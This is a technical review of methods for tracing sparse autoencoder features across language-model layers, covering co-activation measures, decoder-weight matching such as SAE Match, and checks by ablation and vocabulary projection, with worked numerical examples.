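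A trace can explain less when a suite lacks SAEs for some sites in a layer. If a feature is absent from the residual stream after layer 10 and present after layer 11, then layer 11 probably wrote it. With Gemma Scope or Llama Scope, a researcher can look for the feature in that layer's attention and MLP outputs. Qwen-Scope, Bloom's SAEs and gemma-loupe cover only the residual stream, so a researcher using them would have to train more SAEs or intervene on the model to tell whether attention or the MLP wrote the feature.

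The attention SAEs in the two Gemma suites read the heads' outputs before the matrix that maps them into the stream. Multiplying a latent's direction by that matrix gives its direction in the stream, up to a normalisation that Gemma models apply afterwards. This normalisation rescales the result by an amount that depends on the heads' other outputs for that token, so a latent has no fixed strength in the stream. Llama Scope's attention SAEs avoid this problem by reading the output of the whole attention layer. But the Gemma SAEs make it easier to see which heads a latent draws on, because the heads' outputs have not yet been combined.

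Two SAEs trained on the same layer with different random seeds do not learn exactly the same latents. If 30% of the latents in one layer 10 SAE had no counterpart in a second layer 10 SAE, finding that 30% had no counterpart in layer 11 would not be evidence that the model changed anything. Gemma Scope 2 includes extra seeds that can be used to measure this baseline, but only at the four selected layers and for one combination of width and L0. In the 4B model, these are layers 9, 17, 22 and 29, so no two neighbouring layers both have extra seeds.

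### Access through SAELens and Neuronpedia

Most users reach these suites through two free tools. Bloom and Chanin (2024) maintain one of them, *SAELens*, a Python library for training and loading SAEs. It loads an SAE by release name and an identifier for the layer and site, so the same code can go through a whole model layer by layer. For example, its catalogue page for Decode Research's *qwen3.5-27b* lists 64 layers with 81,920 latents each, at both sparsity levels.

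Neuronpedia is a website for browsing latents. Each latent has a page showing the passages that activate it most, the output tokens it promotes and how often it activates. Users can search more than 50 million latents and other vectors by description, or enter text and see which latents activate. They can also amplify a latent and see how the model's output changes.

Layer numbering differs between releases. The Qwen Team's report numbers the layers of Qwen3.5-27B from 1 to 64, while SAELens numbers them from 0 to 63. SAELens names Bloom's dictionaries after the stream entering a layer ("resid_pre") and Qwen-Scope's after the stream leaving it ("resid_post"), so Bloom's layer 8 dictionary describes the stream after layer 7. An error of one layer would hardly matter when labelling a latent, but in a trace it assigns the change to the wrong layer.

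## Tracing features by when they fire together

The simplest way to link the dictionaries of two layers is to run a lot of text through the model and record which latents fire on the same tokens. If a latent in layer 4 and a latent in layer 5 almost always fire together, they probably represent the same feature or closely related ones. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, did this for all 11 pairs of neighbouring layers in GPT-2 small. They used Bloom's SAEs, with 24,576 latents per layer, and 10 million tokens from the Pile, a public text collection. Comparing every latent with every latent in the next layer gives about 6.6 billion pairs of latents. In a short post, *Analyzing how SAE features evolve across a forward pass*, they present the method as a way to estimate, with little compute, how many features in a layer are new and how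 many carry over from the layer before.

Bloom's dictionaries read the residual stream entering each layer, so a link from layer 4 to layer 5 covers the computation done in layer 4. The layer 0 dictionary reads the token's initial vector, before any attention, so its latents can depend only on the token and its position in the text.

### Four measures of joint firing

Suppose an upstream latent fires on 100 tokens, a downstream latent fires on 50, and both fire on 45 of the same tokens. Three of the measures need only these counts:

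Jaccard similarity = both / at least one = 45 / (100 + 50 − 45) ≈ 0.43

Sufficiency = both / upstream = 45 / 100 = 0.45

Necessity = both / downstream = 45 / 50 = 0.90

Here the downstream latent rarely fires without the upstream one, but the upstream one often fires alone. This suggests the downstream latent represents a narrower version of the same concept. Jaccard similarity drops when either latent fires alone, so it cannot show which is broader. Necessity means little if the upstream latent is nearly always on. An upstream latent that fires on 90% of tokens will have a necessity score of about 0.9 with any unrelated downstream latent.

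Counting also requires a cutoff, and because maximum activations vary widely, Balcells and colleagues count a latent as active when it reaches at least 20% of its own maximum. The fourth measure, Pearson correlation, uses the activation values and equals 1 when one latent's activation is an exact increasing linear function of the other's. For rare latents that fire at constant strength, the correlation is about the square root of sufficiency times necessity, so it is high only when both are high. The latents in the example are rare, so if they fired at constant strength, their correlation would be about √(0.45 × 0.90), or 0.64.

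All four measures are less reliable for latents that rarely fire. A latent that fires once per million tokens fires about ten times in the whole sample, and Balcells and colleagues warn that correlations based on so few joint firings may be spurious. Between layers 4 and 5, 86% of pairs fired together ten times or fewer. When Balcells and colleagues recomputed the correlations on 100 million tokens, the average value changed by only 0.00019. That is weak reassurance, because nearly all pairs score close to zero on any amount of text, and tracing relies on the few that score high. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) matches latents by their decoder weights instead, partly because correlations need so much data.

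### How many latents pass through

Balcells and colleagues count a latent as passing through if at least one latent in the next layer is very similar to it. A latent with no such counterpart in the next layer disappears, and one with no counterpart in the previous layer appears. With a correlation threshold of 0.95, more than half of the latents appear and disappear at each layer, and the fraction rises to 80% in the later layers. Balcells and colleagues suggest that early layers may build up features that are used later and then drop out of the residual stream.

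The threshold largely determines these shares. At a threshold of 1, virtually no latents pass through. Lowering it can only add counterparts, and at 0.2 or below many latents have more than ten. The researchers chose 0.95 through a binary search. A person looked at random pairs near a given correlation, judged from GPT-3.5's labels whether the two latents meant the same thing, and moved the threshold up or down accordingly. The researchers say those labels are often inaccurate. A wrong label can make two equivalent latents look different, which raises the threshold and lowers the pass-through share.

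A strict correlation threshold also treats a change in a latent's scope as a disappearance. If two next-layer latents split an upstream latent's tokens evenly, each has a necessity of 1, but the upstream latent's sufficiency for each is only 0.5. If all three fire at constant strength, each downstream latent's correlation with the upstream one is about 0.71. The upstream latent then counts as gone and both downstream latents count as new, although the model may have lost nothing. Dead latents also have no counterparts, but they cannot explain the rise to 80%, since Bloom's dictionaries have none from layer 6 on. The safest reading of the 80% figure is that four in five latents in the later layers have no near-duplicate in the adjacent layer.

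A latent could also seem to vanish because the next layer's SAE fails to represent its feature. To test this, Balcells and colleagues took latents whose necessity was below 0.4 for every latent in the next layer. When such a latent fired, they projected the next layer's reconstruction error, x − x̂, onto the latent's decoder direction. If the feature were still in the residual stream but missing from the next layer's SAE, stronger firing should come with a larger projection. They found no such relationship and suggest that the features no longer exist downstream, possibly because they split or merge.

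The test rules out one explanation, but it does not show that the features have left the stream. Several next-layer latents could together reconstruct the old direction, leaving none of it in the error. Projecting the whole next-layer activation onto the old direction would have been a more direct check. The test also covers fewer latents than the 80% figure. A latent with a correlation of 0.9 counts as having disappeared in that figure, but its necessity would normally be too high for the test to include it.

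### The "panic" chain

One of the clearest cases of pass-through runs from layer 0 to layer 5.

| Latent (layer/number) | Label from GPT-3.5, shortened | Correlation with its counterpart in the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0/21891 | Panic and anxiety | 0.97 |
| 1/19235 | Intense fear or alarm | 0.99 |
| 2/20272 | The word "panic" | 0.99 |
| 3/18762 | Fear or distress | 0.99 |
| 4/17895 | Urgency or crisis | 0.98 |
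| 5/21017 | The concept of panic | 0.96 |

The correlations show that the latents fire on almost the same tokens throughout the chain, so the feature's apparent drift from anxiety to crisis and back comes mostly from the labelling. Because layer 0 has no context to work with, the chain probably starts as a detector for the word "panic" and stays close to that.

Even so, high correlations between neighbours do not guarantee an equally high correlation between the two ends of a chain. Correlations behave like the cosines of angles, and the five angles between neighbours from layer 0 to layer 5 add up to about 50 degrees. In the worst case, the first and last latents would correlate at only about 0.64, so a long chain needs a direct comparison of its ends.

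Word detectors like this one may be unusually easy to trace. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted 364 latents in the same GPT-2 suite that respond to a single whole word, 91% of them in layer 0. By their measure based on decoder directions, these latents persist across layers 2.7 times as strongly as others. "Panic" is therefore a good example of pass-through, but it is a poor basis for predicting how abstract features behave.

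The links can also expose bad labels. The label generated with GPT-3.5 for latent 0/60 says that it responds to padding or cushioning, but the latent correlates at 0.99 with a layer 1 latent whose label includes objects with flat surfaces. Balcells and colleagues checked the text and found that 0/60 responds to the words "pad" and "pads". They found similar errors in the labels for latents that respond to the fragments "ria" and "aur".

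### Specialisation and communities

Some latents seem to be succeeded by narrower ones in later layers. Latent 2/24349 fires on "evidence" in court cases, economic explanations and scientific data, while 4/8314, two layers later, fires on it mainly in court cases. Similarly, a layer 5 latent responds to "special" in several contexts, and a layer 7 latent responds to it in the titles of law enforcement officials. Necessity is well suited to finding such cases because the narrower latent seldom fires without the general one.

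Balcells and colleagues have no theory of how specialisation happens. Attention in layers 2 and 3 is a plausible cause, since it can bring information from earlier words, such as "trial", to the position of "evidence". Feature splitting could produce the same pattern without any change in the model, if the layer 4 SAE has several latents for "evidence" where the layer 2 SAE has one. Training a simple classifier to distinguish court evidence from scientific evidence in the layer 2 activations would help tell these explanations apart.

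To find such families without choosing a word first, the researchers treated latents as nodes in a graph and their similarities as links. They then ran two standard clustering algorithms, Louvain and Leiden, which search for groups with more or stronger internal links than expected by chance. The simplest of these "communities" are chains like the one for "panic", with one latent per layer. Others have several latents in a layer, including one community for C++ and one for various operations.

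These groupings have some independent support. The algorithms used only firing patterns, yet in the communities the paper highlights, latents from the same layer also point in similar directions, with cosine similarities of at least 0.75. But one Pearson-based community combines "Allen" and "Adams", which share little beyond being names. The results also depend on the similarity measure, the cutoff for a link (often as low as 0.1) and whether stronger links count for more. The evidence is a set of examples, so it is unclear how many communities are coherent.

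### Checking the links by ablation

Two latents can fire together without either affecting the other. To test how often a link is causal, Balcells and colleagues encoded the residual stream with the upstream layer's SAE, set one latent to zero and decoded the result. They added back the SAE's original reconstruction error so that only the chosen latent's contribution was missing. They then ran the next layer and measured how much the downstream latent changed. For each measure, they divided the scores into ten bins and sampled ten latent pairs per bin for each pair of layers, or about 1,100 pairs in total.

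The average effect rose with similarity on all four measures, least clearly for Jaccard, so joint firing is a weak indicator of causal influence. Part of the effect is expected even if layer 4 does nothing with the feature. If the feature stays in the residual stream, deleting its direction before layer 4 also removes it from the input to layer 5.

The check has two weaknesses. It measures the change in the downstream latent's raw activation, so latents with large activations can dominate the averages. It also removes only one latent at a time. If either of two upstream latents is enough to activate the downstream one, the downstream latent still activates when one of them is removed, so a real cause appears to have no effect.

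### Do latents combine like AND and OR gates?

This redundancy is a particular problem for the strongest interpretation of joint firing, that latents in one layer combine like logic gates to produce latents in the next. Balcells and colleagues searched for downstream latents with exactly two upstream partners scoring at least 0.999 on necessity or sufficiency. They interpret high necessity as resembling an AND gate. For example, a layer 2 latent for Estonia has two such partners in layer 1, one for Baltic places and one for names connected with Estonia. High sufficiency suggests an OR gate, as when two layer 0 latents for uses of "Life" each lead to a layer 1 latent for the word.

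These scores establish only one of the two conditions for an AND gate. If two upstream latents each have a necessity of 0.99, both are active on at least 98% of the tokens where the downstream latent fires. But an AND gate also requires the downstream latent to fire whenever both upstream latents do. Suppose the upstream latents fire together on 1,000 tokens, and the downstream latent fires on only 50 of those and on no others. Both necessities are 1, but the downstream latent fires on only 5% of the tokens where both upstream latents do, so something else must determine when it fires.

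Testing whether a downstream latent acts as an OR gate over upstream latents requires measuring the share of its firings on which at least one of them is active, which sufficiency does not capture. Suppose two upstream latents fire on 20 tokens each, always together with a downstream latent that fires on 1,000. Their sufficiency is perfect, but they account for at most 40 of the 1,000 firings.

The labels suggest that some of the gates are also simpler than they look. In the Estonia example, a broad latent and a narrow one may both respond to the same word, in which case the narrow one might be enough. The "Life" example probably involves tokenisation. GPT-2 has different tokens for "Life" with and without a space before it, and the label for one upstream latent mentions MetLife and Half-Life, where no space precedes the word. If so, the gate is a real OR, but it only merges two versions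 of the same word.

A downstream latent's threshold can also determine whether it behaves like an AND gate or an OR gate, even when the upstream latents add to its score in the same way. If two upstream latents each add 3 to the score, a threshold of 5 means that both must fire, while a threshold of 2 means that either is enough.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) includes this additive case as a third type, the ADDER gate. The paper covers connections between whole components, such as attention heads and MLPs, rather than SAE latents, but its reasoning also applies to latents. Removing inputs from a normal run reveals every input to an AND gate, because removing any one of them turns the output off. It can miss inputs to an OR gate, because the other input keeps the output on. Restoring inputs to a corrupted run reveals every input to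 an OR gate but can miss inputs to an AND gate. Telling the gates apart therefore takes both kinds of intervention.

A later study tested combinations of latents on a much larger scale. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, looked for triples in which a residual-stream latent s and a latent u in the next layer's MLP output together predict a residual-stream latent t after that layer. Their score is

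[E(t | s, u) − E(t | s) − E(t | u) + E(t)] / sd(t)

where E(t | s, u) is the average activation of t when both s and u are active, and sd(t) is the standard deviation of t. The score asks whether t is stronger when both are active than one would expect from their separate averages. The researchers then removed u's contribution on tokens where both s and u were active, and counted an effect as strong if t changed by at least two of its standard deviations.

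In Pythia-160M, a small open model, 38,125 of the 262,735 candidate triples that joint firing suggested between layers 7 and 8 met this standard (14.5%). In Gemma 3 4B, 12,139 of 30,000 triples met it (about 40%), but the researchers tested only the highest-ranked candidates there. The standard accepts changes in either direction, so u may suppress t in some of the triples that met it.

A smaller experiment on Pythia further complicates the gate interpretation. When Droste and colleagues removed s instead, u's activation fell by at least two standard deviations in 92% of the 4,096 highest-ranked pairs. The residual-stream latent s therefore often helps activate the MLP latent u, whereas a gate in the simplest picture has two independent inputs. If s activates u and u then activates t, the pair could pass both ablation tests without any gate at t.

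### Co-activation in larger models

In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran the most extensive later test of joint firing on a larger model, analysing one prompt at a time. They used Gemma Scope's residual-stream SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. They kept latents that were among the five strongest on at least one token of a prompt, and linked latents in neighbouring layers if their activations correlated above 0.9 across the prompt's tokens. After discarding latents that fire on more than 1% of ordinary text, they treated each connected group as a "component".

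This correlation requirement is much easier to meet than the one for GPT-2. A typical prompt about capital cities has only around 30 tokens, and two latents that both fire on "China" and nowhere else in the prompt can correlate perfectly even if they have little else in common. Deng and colleagues therefore tested the components by switching off the one for China, amplifying the one for Nigeria, and checking whether the model answered a question about China as though it were about Nigeria. They did the same for relations, such as replacing "capital" with "language", and for country and relation together.

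| Task | Changing the concept | Changing the relation | Changing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about 10 countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translating 11 English words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Transforming 8 verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The percentages are the shares of attempts that produced the intended answer. On the country task, using only the most influential latent from each component lowered the three rates to 83%, 83% and 75%, so the components contain more relevant information than their most influential latents do alone. However, the researchers selected or combined components by hand, with different rules for different tasks. Removing the verb components also reduced accuracy on country facts to 73%, so they were not specific to verbs. The interventions show that a component as a whole affects the answer, but not that each link inside it is causal.

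Eight of the ten country components begin in the first layer, while most relation components occupy only the last quarter to half of the network. Deng and colleagues suggest that the model represents concrete entities early and abstract relations later. The prompts may contribute to this difference, because a latent can respond at once to a country's name in the text, whereas identifying the requested relation requires combining several words.

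*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, 2026) uses joint firing across layers to detect when a text falls outside a chosen subject area, without claiming that one latent causes another. Working with Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Shaheen and Mendelson averaged each latent's activation over a whole text and kept the ten strongest latents in each layer. They then recorded which of these occurred together in neighbouring layers for texts within the area. In one analysis, they scored new texts by how many of these pairs each contained. The AUROC, the chance that a random text from inside the area scores higher than a random text from outside it, was 0.92, compared with 0.84 for single-layer sets of latents. Sequences across three layers did no better than pairs.

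Pairs of latents therefore carry information about a text that the latents of one layer do not. But Shaheen and Mendelson average over the text, so two latents can form a pair without ever firing on the same token. They also note that their lists include many incidental combinations. Their result supports using joint firing to recognise a kind of text, which requires much less than tracing how one feature turns into another.

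## Tracing features by comparing dictionary weights

Counting how often latents fire together takes millions of tokens, and rare latents may still fire too seldom for a reliable count. Comparing the dictionaries' weights instead requires no text.

Decoder weights can be compared across layers because all of a model's residual-stream SAEs describe the same space. If layer 11 doesn't change a feature, the feature's direction stays in the stream, so the SAEs before and after that layer should each have a latent whose decoder vector points in that direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For two dictionaries with 16,384 latents each, one matrix multiplication gives all 268 million pairwise similarities.

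Encoder directions are less useful than decoder directions for matching features across layers. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, found that encoder weights alone matched features poorly between two layers of Gemma 2 2B, while decoder weights alone did about as well as both together. A likely reason is that an encoder direction has to separate its latent from others that overlap with it, so it depends on what else is in the dictionary.

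Dictionary weights can be compared directly only if their vectors share coordinates. This rules out Gemma Scope's attention SAEs, whose vectors in Gemma 2 2B have 2,048 numbers, while the residual stream's have 2,304. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* therefore trains its own attention SAEs.

Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that two latents can have identical directions but never fire together, or always fire together but have orthogonal directions, even when both SAEs reconstruct every activation exactly. For example, two dictionaries might each split one direction into a latent for court documents and a latent for news. The court latent in one and the news latent in the other then point the same way but never fire together. Conversely, latents for two properties that always occur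 together fire on the same tokens but can point at right angles to each other. The proof concerns two SAEs at one site, but the same mismatch could also occur between neighbouring layers.

### Nearest neighbour and one-to-one assignment

A table of similarities does not yet say which latents correspond. Suppose the earlier layer has latents A and B, the later layer has latents 1 and 2, and the cosine similarities are:

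| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Latent A | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Latent B | 0.85 | 0.20 |

The nearest-neighbour rule matches each earlier latent to the most similar later one. Earlier latents A and B both match latent 1, which leaves latent 2 without a predecessor. One-to-one assignment uses every latent exactly once and maximises the total similarity. Pairing A with 1 and B with 2 gives 0.90 + 0.20 = 1.10, while pairing A with 2 and B with 1 gives 0.80 + 0.85 = 1.65. One-to-one assignment therefore uses the second pairing, even though A is more similar to latent 1 than to latent 2.

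Either answer can be right. If A and B merge into one feature, nearest neighbour is correct, and assignment adds a false link from A to latent 2. If A and B continue as separate features and A's two similarities differ only by noise, assignment finds a link that nearest neighbour misses.

The rule also affects how many latents appear to survive. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), a study of language models with some of their weights removed, uses two further rules. Mutual nearest neighbour keeps a pair only if each latent is the other's best match. Greedy matching takes the most similar pair first, removes both latents and repeats. In the example, the rules give these shares of matched latents at two minimum similarities:

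| Rule | Pairs | Matched at 0.70 | Matched at 0.82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | A–1, B–1 | 100% | 100% |
| Mutual nearest neighbour | A–1 | 50% | 50% |
| Greedy one-to-one | A–1, B–2 | 50% | 50% |
| One-to-one assignment | A–2, B–1 | 100% | 50% |

Without a minimum similarity, one-to-one matching pairs every latent in any two dictionaries of equal width, even if the dictionaries are unrelated. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) calls latents without a real counterpart "orphans" and finds that this kind of matching pairs them with relatively unrelated latents.

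### SAE Match and threshold folding

Balagansky and colleagues call their method SAE Match. It treats two dictionaries as the same list in a different order and searches for the reordering π that brings the weights closest together. For decoder directions dᵢ in one layer and eⱼ in the other, it minimises

Σᵢ ‖dᵢ − e_π(i)‖²

Multiplying out each term gives ‖dᵢ‖² + ‖e_π(i)‖² − 2 dᵢ·e_π(i). Every reordering uses each vector once, so the squared lengths have the same total for every π. Minimising the distance therefore means maximising the sum of the dot products, a standard problem with efficient solvers. If all the vectors have length 1, the dot products are cosine similarities and the result is the one-to-one assignment described above.

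Directions of length 1 contain no information about scale, and in Gemma 2 the residual stream vectors grow longer with depth. Balagansky and colleagues noticed that the JumpReLU thresholds, the scores that latents must exceed to fire, grow along with them. They therefore "fold" each latent's threshold θ into its weights by dividing the encoder direction and offset by θ, multiplying the decoder direction by θ, and setting the threshold to 1.

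Folding leaves the SAE's output unchanged, but makes each decoder vector's length reflect how strongly its latent must fire to count as active. For example, a latent with a threshold of 5, a score of 20 and a decoder vector d adds 20d to the reconstruction. After folding, its score is 4, which is above the new threshold of 1. Its decoder vector is now 5d, so it still adds 4 × 5d = 20d.

This changes which pairs look close. For two latents with thresholds θ and φ and unit directions d and e, the folded squared distance is

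‖θd − φe‖² = θ² + φ² − 2θφ cos(d, e)

Suppose a latent with a threshold of 1 has two candidates in the next layer. The first has a cosine similarity of 0.9 and a threshold of 2, so its squared distance is 1 + 4 − 3.6 = 1.4. The second has a cosine similarity of 0.6 and a threshold of 1, so its squared distance is 1 + 1 − 1.2 = 0.8. The second is nearer by folded distance, although it points in a less similar direction. In a full assignment, the squared thresholds cancel out as before and the decoder part of the objective becomes the sum of θφ cos(d, e), so pairs with high thresholds count for more.

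The evidence that folding improves the matches is mixed. Folded matching gave a lower error on the folded weights, but this was almost guaranteed because it minimises that error. Better evidence is that the matched latents were also more likely to fire together, and that a language model judged more of the pairs to have the same meaning. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, found less benefit. In its test on layers 14 and 15, folding helped to rescale activations when carrying them from one dictionary to the other but hardly changed which pairs the assignment found. Matching by nearest neighbour in cosine similarity predicted the layer 15 activations better than any of the one-to-one assignments, perhaps because it allows latents to merge.

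### What SAE Match found in Gemma 2 2B

Balagansky and colleagues applied the method to Gemma Scope's residual-stream SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers numbered from 0 to 25. To check the matches, they gave GPT-4o mini the labels that GPT-4o had written for each matched pair of latents on Neuronpedia, and asked whether the meanings were different, possibly similar or the same. They collected about 1,600 judgments along 100 paths through 16 layers.

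The judge compared only the labels, not the text on which the latents fire. Its standard for "same" was also loose. An example in its instructions gives the top score to a pair of labels where one is about data labelling and classification and the other is about identifiers in a structured format. The judge could therefore have treated two latents as one feature because they shared a broad topic, or missed a real match because a label was inaccurate.

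Almost no pairs counted as the same in the early layers, and the number began to rise only after layer 10. The share of matched latents that fire together followed a similar pattern but did not fall to zero, so some of the early matches may be real despite their labels.

The researchers' main explanation is uneven sparsity. Their SAEs have L0 values of 102, 108, 141, 59, 125 and 68 in layers 0 to 5. If 141 latents are active in one layer and 59 in the next, one-to-one matching cannot carry all of them over. When the researchers chose SAEs with more even L0 values, the matched latents predicted the next layer's activations much better. But uneven sparsity cannot be the whole explanation, because the judge still found almost no matches from layer 5 to layer 10, where L0 only ranges from 68 to 77. The researchers also suggest that early latents may respond to several unrelated things, which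 would make them hard to label.

To see how many layers features last, Balagansky and colleagues matched features in layers 10, 12 and 20 with those in every later layer and averaged the judge's scores, which ranged from 1 for "different" to 3 for "same". Similarity declined gradually and remained substantial for about five layers. Only five layers follow layer 20, so that comparison could not show similarity lasting longer. An average score cannot show how many individual latents persist, because an average of 2 could mean that every pair is doubtful or that half are the same and half are different.

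Distant layers can also be linked by composing matches between neighbouring layers. If latent 40 in layer 10 matches latent 7 in layer 11, and that one matches latent 912 in layer 12, the composed match for latent 40 is latent 912. With 26 dictionaries, 25 matchings between neighbours can replace 325 direct ones. However, errors accumulate. If each step were right 90% of the time and later steps never corrected an error, only 59% of the links would still be right after five steps. In Gemma, composed matches worked adequately for nearby layers, especially late in the model, but were worse than direct matches for layers farther apart.

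### The layer-skipping test

A stricter check uses the matches to replace a layer. Balagansky and colleagues encoded the residual stream with one layer's SAE, assigned each latent's activation to its match in the next layer's dictionary, and decoded the result with that dictionary. They then used the decoded vector in place of the next layer's output. If features mostly carry over and the matches are right, the model should predict text almost as well as before.

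From about layer 10 on, skipping a layer this way raised the loss only slightly. The researchers tested web text, Wikipedia articles and code, and the loss rose least on web text. They conclude that the matched latents have similar meanings.

A simpler way to skip a layer is to rebuild the activation with the earlier layer's own SAE and pass it on without matching any features. The matched version did worse than this in the early layers and about as well in later ones, though in a separate test on layers 20 and 21 it still raised the loss more. The layer-skipping test therefore shows that the later matches do little damage, but it gives no evidence that they capture what the skipped layer does, since one layer changes the stream only modestly and leaving it unchanged works at least as well.

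The researchers also measured how well the decoded vector approximates the real one. They call this measure explained variance, but the formula they print is

Var(x̂ − x) / Var(x)

This is the unexplained share. Their discussion treats higher values as better, so the plots presumably show 1 minus this ratio.

Explained variance also depended on sparsity, peaking at an L0 of about 70 among five pairs of SAEs for layers 20 and 21. The researchers suggest that sparser SAEs miss too much of the activation, and that wrong matches add noise when more than 100 latents are active. The loss, however, kept improving as L0 rose, so the best L0 for matching features may differ from the best L0 for reconstruction alone.

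The distance between matched weights is also a rough measure of confidence in the match. Explained variance was higher when Balagansky and colleagues moved only the closest pairs to the new dictionary and decoded the remaining latents with the old one. Pairs that the judge called the same also tended to be closer. But typical distances differ between pairs of layers, so a single cutoff does not work for the whole model. The researchers acknowledge that some features have no one-to-one match.

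### How the weight-based rules compare with a text-based one

A later paper, *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026), tested distances between decoder directions on two models and over longer spans of layers. It argues that decoder directions from distant layers are hard to compare because each SAE learned to reconstruct a different distribution of activations. The paper instead compares latents by the contexts in which they fire. For each latent, its method takes up to 500 tokens on which the latent fires most strongly and looks up the target layer's activations on those tokens. It then computes the Wasserstein distance between the two latents' sets of activations, which is the least total movement needed to turn one set into the other. Two latents are close if they fire in contexts that the target layer represents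 similarly, even if they never fire on the same token.

A language model wrote labels for 100 latents and their matches, then judged whether each pair was similar. The table gives the percentage of pairs it judged similar. "Composed" matches go through every layer in between.

| Model and layers | Folded distance | Folded distance, composed | Cosine | Cosine, composed | Text-based method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
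| GPT-2, 5 and 6 | 55.6 | — | 66.2 | — | 68.2 |
| GPT-2, 5 and 11 | 22.2 | 6.8 | 20.0 | 7.8 | 23.2 |
| GPT-2, 0 and 11 | 10.0 | 6.0 | 12.4 | 5.4 | 17.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 and 13 | 17.2 | — | 20.4 | — | 58.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 and 25 | 6.6 | 11.2 | 10.0 | 9.4 | 33.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 0 and 25 | 8.0 | 5.2 | 8.4 | 4.4 | 34.8 |

The GPT-2 rows use residual-stream SAEs. For neighbouring layers, cosine similarity does about as well as the text-based method. With 100 latents, a share near 66% has a standard error of almost five percentage points, so the two-point gap between the methods could easily be due to chance. All the methods do much worse over longer spans, and composed matches do worse than direct ones in every comparison except the folded distance between Gemma layers 12 and 25.

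The Gemma rows use SAEs trained on MLP outputs, which explains much of why the weight-based rules perform poorly there. The MLP in layer 13 need not write the same directions as the one in layer 12, even if the features that layer 12 wrote are still in the residual stream. These rows therefore provide little evidence about whether features persist in the stream. They suggest that latents in different MLPs can fire in similar contexts while writing different directions.

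The test may favour the text-based method, because the judge's labels come from the text that activates each latent, which that method also uses. The "folded distance" columns test only part of SAE Match, because Cao and colleagues used its folded decoder vectors but matched each latent to its nearest neighbour instead of solving the one-to-one assignment. When they replaced latents with their matches in the GPT-2 layer 6 reconstruction, the three matching rules gave almost the same loss, between 3.774 and 3.776.

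### Do features persist or turn over?

The results from SAE Match and from joint firing seem to conflict, but they can both be true because the two studies counted different things. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* cites SAE Match for the view that most residual-stream features change relatively little across layers. The joint-firing evidence is that more than half of latents in GPT-2 small appear or vanish at each layer.

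Balcells and colleagues counted a feature as persisting only if its latent had a correlation of at least 0.95 with a latent in the next layer. SAE Match has no such threshold and gives every latent a partner, so no latent can appear or vanish. Its evidence for persistence is the average similarity between the labels of matched latents. If a matched pair had a correlation of 0.8 and both labels were about legal terms, the feature would count as having disappeared in the first study and as the same feature in the second.

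The measures can disagree widely when a latent splits. If the next layer's dictionary divides a latent's tokens equally between two latents, the 0.95 rule counts one disappearance and two new latents. But in the idealised split that Suvorikova and colleagues analyse, both new latents keep the original direction, so comparing weights would show two perfect continuations.

The models also differ in depth, with 12 layers in GPT-2 small and 26 in Gemma 2 2B, so more change per layer in GPT-2 would be unsurprising. The GPT-2 rows in the table above suggest that the definition of persistence matters too. With different SAEs for the same model, the judge accepted about two thirds of the nearest neighbours between layers 5 and 6, far more persistence than under the 0.95 rule.

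In GPT-2, the share of latents with a close counterpart is lowest in the later layers, while in Gemma, judged similarity is highest there. Uneven sparsity and possibly poor labels in the early Gemma layers could explain part of this contrast, but the models may also differ. Running both measures on the same dictionaries would help separate these explanations. Balcells and colleagues briefly tried cosine similarity on GPT-2, found it less useful on its own, and suggested combining it with joint firing.

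### Projecting latents onto the vocabulary

Weights can also show how a whole dictionary changes with depth, without matching any latents. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compare each latent with the embedding matrix, which supplies the tokens' initial vectors, and the unembedding matrix, which produces the next-token scores. They multiply the encoder direction by the embedding matrix to find which input tokens would tend to activate the latent. They multiply the decoder direction by the unembedding matrix, after a normalisation step, to find which output tokens the latent promotes.

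Either product gives one score per token in the vocabulary. Liu and Deng use three tests to decide whether the top tokens form a coherent group. The ten highest-scoring tokens must have similar spellings, as "http" and "https" do, and similar embeddings. The scores of the top 100 must also be concentrated on a few tokens. The cutoffs are the median values at one reference layer, which for output tokens lies two thirds of the way through the model.

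In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of latents that the projections tie to input tokens is high in the first layers and negligible after the first third of the model. The share tied to output tokens starts near zero and climbs to over 50% in the last layer. Latents thus tend to detect the current token in early layers and predict the next token in late ones.

Gemma 2 2B and 9B do not show this clean division. With either projection, the share of token-related latents starts high, falls in the middle and rises again towards the end. Liu and Deng attribute the difference to tied embeddings: the Gemma models use the same matrix for input and output. If an early latent for the word "dog" points along the embedding of "dog", it also points along the direction that promotes "dog" as an output. The output projection would therefore count it as token-related even if it only recognises the word. Llama has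 separate matrices, so the two roles can be told apart. The SAEs also contribute, because a latent's encoder and decoder directions are more alike in Gemma Scope (average cosine similarity of about 0.8 for the 9B model) than in Llama Scope.

The percentages depend on the cutoffs. For output tokens in Gemma 2 2B, the average share across layers is 24%, but it ranges from 50% with looser cutoffs to 10% with stricter ones. The output curves keep nearly the same shape across that range, and the input curves are somewhat less stable. A language model that read the top tokens agreed well with the classification, but Liu and Deng showed it only latents that passed all three tests or failed all three, which leaves out the borderline cases.

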